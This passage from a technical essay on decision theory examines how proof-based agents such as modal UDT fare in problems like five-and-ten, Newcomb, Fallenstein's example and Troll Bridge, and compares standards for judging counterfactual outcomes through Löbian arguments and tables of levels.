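4. Put a program that simply takes one action in the agent's place, and do this for each action.

For modal agents, one can run all four with the level calculation.

### What the agent can prove about each action

The first test comes from *Third-person counterfactuals*, where Fallenstein asks what would have happened if a given agent had acted differently. The counterfactual is "third-person" because someone else is judging the agent. An agent that is still deciding uses first-person ones. Under the stricter definition mentioned earlier, which accepts a proof about an action only if PA doesn't refute the action, there are three possibilities for each action:

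- PA proves exactly one outcome, and the action leads to it.
- PA proves every outcome, because it refutes the action. Fallenstein says that we then "don't have enough counterfactuals".
- PA proves no outcome. The counterfactuals are then "ambiguous", because PA leaves open cases in which the action has different outcomes.

A table of levels shows which outcomes are provable for each action. If the action has the same outcome at every level where the agent takes it, only that outcome is provable. If the outcome varies across those levels, no outcome is provable. If the agent doesn't take the action at any level, every outcome is provable.

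Fallenstein calls an agent and its universe *fully informative* if every action leads to some outcome. They are *sufficiently informative* if they are fully informative or if PA proves that at least one action leads to the best outcome. The weaker condition covers harmless cases such as modal UDT in the five-and-ten universe when it tries action 10 first. PA then proves that the agent takes 10 and therefore doesn't take 5, but the agent still gets the best outcome.

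Modal UDT does well by this standard whenever the pair is sufficiently informative. If the pair is fully informative, each action has one provable outcome, and the search, which starts with the best outcome, stops at the best of these. If PA proves that some action leads to the best outcome, the search stops at that outcome, and the agent gets it because PA proves only truths. The default action plays no part in either case. Fallenstein admits that the result is "rather trivial", but it helps identify when we have no grounds to expect the agent to do well.

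The test has to use the agent's own axioms. Nate Soares's *A different angle on UDT* describes GlobalUDT, a procedure that takes any agent and any environment and searches for the best strategy available to that agent. GlobalUDT gives the right answer about modal UDT when it and modal UDT both use PA. If GlobalUDT uses ZFC, it can recommend bad strategies to the PA agent. ZFC can prove what that agent does, so it can also prove that the agent doesn't take any other action. It then follows vacuously that taking any of those other actions leads to the best outcome.

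### Changing the settings and the axioms

Whether a universe is informative depends on the agent, and changing an agent's action order produces a different agent. The first test therefore needs repeating after every change made in the second.

Modal UDT ranks outcomes only by the order in which it checks them, so reversing that order changes its goal and makes it aim for the worst outcome. But for an agent that stores a utility for each action and then compares the utilities, the order of each list is only a setting, so the test should vary it.

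For the third test, one can add the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ and increase n. Any length limit on the agent's searches should increase too, but there is no general rule for how much, because proofs that a search failed can be very long. As Duclaux and colleagues point out, a self-fulfilling fact, such as the cooperation of two DUPOCs, doesn't have this problem, because its proof fits within the limit at which it holds.

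The table applies the tests to problems from the earlier sections. The consistency bet is the universe that rewards action 1 if PA is consistent and action 2 if it isn't. The harder bet replaces "PA is consistent" with "PA does not prove its own inconsistency". In Eisenstat's universe, only the payoff of action 1 depends on PA's consistency. In every row except the first, the agent is modal UDT with plain PA, and it first tries action 1, action 5 or one-boxing, depending on the problem.

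| Problem | Agent gets | Provable outcomes | With other settings | With stronger axioms | Best constant program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five and ten, agent with badly ordered lists | 5 | 5 for action 5, all for action 10 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| Five and ten | 10 | 5 for action 5, 10 for action 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Consistency bet | 0 | none for action 1, 0 for action 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder bet, default action 2 | 0 | none for either | 10 | 10 | 10 |
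| Eisenstat's universe | 5 | 0 for action 1, 5 for action 2 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Newcomb, predictor searches for proofs, default one-box | 0 | none for either | at most 1,000 | at most 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Evil problem with two actions | 5 | 5 for both | 5 | 10 | 10 |

Only the agent with the badly ordered lists fails because of its settings alone. It still gets 5 with stronger axioms, because the Löbian argument against action 10 also works in the stronger system, but it gets 10 with a better list.

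In the two bets, the settings matter only because the axioms are too weak. In Newcomb's problem, neither the settings nor the axioms explain why the agent doesn't get the million.

Eisenstat's universe shows why the first test isn't enough. It is fully informative in both action orders, but the provable outcome of action 1 is 0 in one order and 10 in the other. So even when an agent has exactly one provable outcome for every action, its choice can still depend on the action order.

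Changing the victim's action order doesn't help in the evil problem. The new program gets 5 in a new evil problem built around it, and the levels show that it also gets 5 in the old problem, where the universe still compares it with the original victim.

### Replacing the agent or changing its action

Unlike the first test, the fourth measures success by whether another program would have done better in the agent's place. The optimality theorem uses this standard, and so does *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026), which compares decision theories by the utility expected after swapping one for another. That comparison assumes that a theory affects utility only through the action it selects, which is much the same restriction as extensionality.

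The first test is to work out what this same agent would have got by acting differently. Fallenstein thought this was the question "we really care about".

The two standards judge evil problems differently. By the replacement standard, the victim fails, because a program that always takes the other action gets more. By the same-agent standard, the victim has done as well as it could, because if it had acted otherwise, the copy that the universe compares it with would have too, and the two would still have matched.

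The contrast is sharper with Skalse's two boxes. Modal UDT's choice of the transparent box is strictly better by the same-agent standard, because the opaque box would have been empty if the agent were one that takes it, but it costs the agent $1,000 by the replacement standard.

The standards disagree because the universe contains two copies of the agent's program. Replacing the agent changes only one copy, while supposing that the program returns something else changes both. A comment under *A different angle on UDT* discusses such a universe, where the program always returns Low. If it returned High instead, the outcome would be 3 if only the agent changed and 1 if both copies changed, and there would be no outcome if only the other copy changed. The commenter doubted that any of these answers is objectively correct. The same doubt applies to the prisoner's dilemma against a copy, where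 the right move depends on whether one thinks a player could change its own move without changing the copy's.

The same-agent standard also needs a method to determine what the agent would have got. Fallenstein's definition provides one, and its answer in the evil problem matches common sense, but *Third-person counterfactuals* warns that its answers don't always do so.

### A problem that passes the first two tests

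Fallenstein's example has two actions and three outcomes:

- Action 2 always gives the middle outcome.
- Action 1 gives the best outcome, unless PA proves that the agent doesn't take action 1. In that case it gives the worst.

Let A₁ stand for "the agent takes action 1". The best outcome occurs exactly when A₁ ∧ ¬□¬A₁ holds, and the worst exactly when A₁ ∧ □¬A₁ holds.

Action 1 looks like the obvious choice. PA proves only truths, so if an agent really takes action 1, PA has not proved that it doesn't, and the agent gets the best outcome. Modal UDT nevertheless takes action 2. The proof first shows that PA proves A₁ → □¬A₁, or "if the agent takes action 1, it is provable that it doesn't":

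1. Suppose that A₁ → □¬A₁ is provable. By the rules of the universe, "action 1 yields the worst outcome" is then provable as well.
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA proves that action 2 yields the middle outcome, so the search reaches that pair at the latest and never gets to the default. To have taken action 1, the agent must have found a proof that action 1 yields the best outcome or the middle one.
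3. There are now proofs of two different outcomes for action 1. Together they refute it, so □¬A₁ holds.
4. Under the supposition in step 1, A₁ therefore implies □¬A₁. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves □(A₁ → □¬A₁) → (A₁ → □¬A₁), and by Löb's theorem it proves A₁ → □¬A₁.

If the agent took action 1, PA would therefore have proved that it doesn't, which is impossible because PA proves only truths. The agent takes action 2 and gets the middle outcome. Nothing in the argument depends on which action the agent tries first. The levels confirm this:

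| Level | Action 1 tried first | Outcome | Action 2 tried first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | worst | action 2 | middle |
| 1 | action 2 | middle | action 1 | worst |
| 2 and above | action 2 | middle | action 2 | middle |

In both orders, the agent takes action 1 at exactly one level and gets the worst outcome there. PA therefore proves one outcome for each action, the worst for action 1 and the middle for action 2. The universe is fully informative, and neither the action order nor the default makes any difference. Modal UDT has chosen correctly by the same-agent standard, but a program that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome.

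The third test gives different results for the two orders. If the agent tries action 1 first and has the axiom that PA is consistent, level 0 no longer counts for its search, so it takes action 1 and gets the best outcome. If it tries action 2 first, adding consistency axioms never helps, because each one only adds a level at the bottom where the agent takes action 2. When the agent switches to action 1, it has not taken that action at any lower level, so □¬A₁ is true and the outcome is the worst.

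Trying action 1 first doesn't always keep the agent from taking action 2. Fallenstein notes that one can define a matching problem for a stronger proof system, in which the universe depends on what that system proves instead of what PA proves. The agent then takes action 2 whichever action it tries first.

### A faulty counterfactual or an unfair problem

On one reading, the fault lies in the agent's notion of a counterfactual, not in the settings. Modal UDT judges action 1 by the cases PA can't rule out in which the agent takes action 1. In this problem, PA "proves" in every such case that the agent doesn't take action 1, and the agent responds by taking it. These cases are a poor guide to what action 1 would bring about, because the implicit chicken rule selected them. Eisenstat made a similar criticism of his own example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and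 Logical Counterfactuals*, where the agent reasons backward from the action to its cause.

On the other reading, the problem is at fault. The universe's payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent, so it doesn't provably depend on the action alone, and the optimality theorem gives no guarantee. Fallenstein suspected that the problem isn't provably extensional but had not checked. One can confirm this with a program that takes action 1 only if PA is consistent but proves its own inconsistency. At level 1, this program takes action 1 and gets the worst outcome, while a program that always takes action 1 gets the best outcome. PA therefore can't prove that programs with the same action get the same outcome.

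But the charge of unfairness is weaker here than it was against LaVictoire's two universes. In those, a program could take the rewarded action and still get the bad outcome, whereas here every program that really takes action 1 gets the best outcome, even though PA can't prove this. Unfairness also doesn't explain why the first test gives a confident answer. In the consistency bet, the test at least marks the outcome of action 1 as ambiguous, but in Fallenstein's problem it marks everything as known.

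*Troll Bridge* moves the dispute to a problem that is provably extensional. A troll blows up a bridge if the traveller crosses it "for a dumb reason", which in the first version means that PA is inconsistent. Crossing safely is worth 10, being blown up −10, and staying put 0. This is Eisenstat's universe with different numbers, and the post credits its results to him. The agent proves that crossing leads to an explosion, so it stays put.

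A commenter objected that the argument depends on what the agent does in its "else" clause. In the levels, this is true of modal UDT, which crosses safely if it tries staying put first. The post replies that it would be worrying if an agent's good sense depended on such a detail, and that one can in any case adjust the troll to punish whatever counts as a dumb reason for the new agent. Fallenstein's problem needs no such adjustment when the action order changes, because its condition is simply whether PA refutes the action.

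Staying put may be reasonable for an agent that acts only on proofs, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. The post therefore adds an agent that weighs probabilities. This agent crosses if it assigns crossing probability zero, stays put if it assigns staying probability zero, and otherwise takes the action with the higher expected utility, staying put in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the first rule. If it is provable that crossing yields −10, the agent expects less from crossing than from staying. It could then cross only because of the first rule, so the troll would blow up the bridge and crossing would yield −10. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing yields −10, and the agent stays put.

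This agent would refuse to cross even if the explosion meant a loss of only 0.000001, because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion. If the agent crosses in a tie instead, the same proof works for a troll that also punishes ties. Occasional random crossings don't help against a troll that punishes those as well. According to the post, an agent that learns which logical statements to believe may cross successfully for a long time, then find the Löbian proof and stop crossing.

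Some readers thought the agent's reasoning was sane. They argued that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea and hence that its logic is consistent, which only an inconsistent logic can prove. The post's author answered with a chess example. A player sees a forced checkmate in four moves that begins by putting the queen in danger. The player reasons that only poor players endanger their queen and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the move must be bad. But the move looks bad only because the player has assumed that whoever makes it plays badly.

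Another commenter thought the agent's conditional was right for an observer but wrong for the agent. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should infer that its logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion, but an agent deciding whether to cross should consider only what crossing would cause. If this is correct, proofs about the agent are a good way to predict what it does but a poor way to work out what it could have achieved, and the first test has the same fault.

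Defenders of proof-based agents reply that it makes sense for the agent to treat its action as controlling whether PA is consistent. On this view, the agent's reasoning is not dumb, and a troll that punishes it is unfair. According to *Troll Bridge*, whether the example counts against proof-based agents depends almost entirely on whether one accepts that kind of control.

The defence is harder to make for Fallenstein's problem. If we suppose that the agent takes action 1 and leave everything that PA proves as it is, there is no refutation of action 1 and the outcome is the best one. If we instead let PA's theorems change to fit the new action, the result is the same as long as PA still proves only truths. Reaching the worst outcome requires supposing that PA proves something false, and no change to the agent's action order or default removes that supposition from its reasoning.
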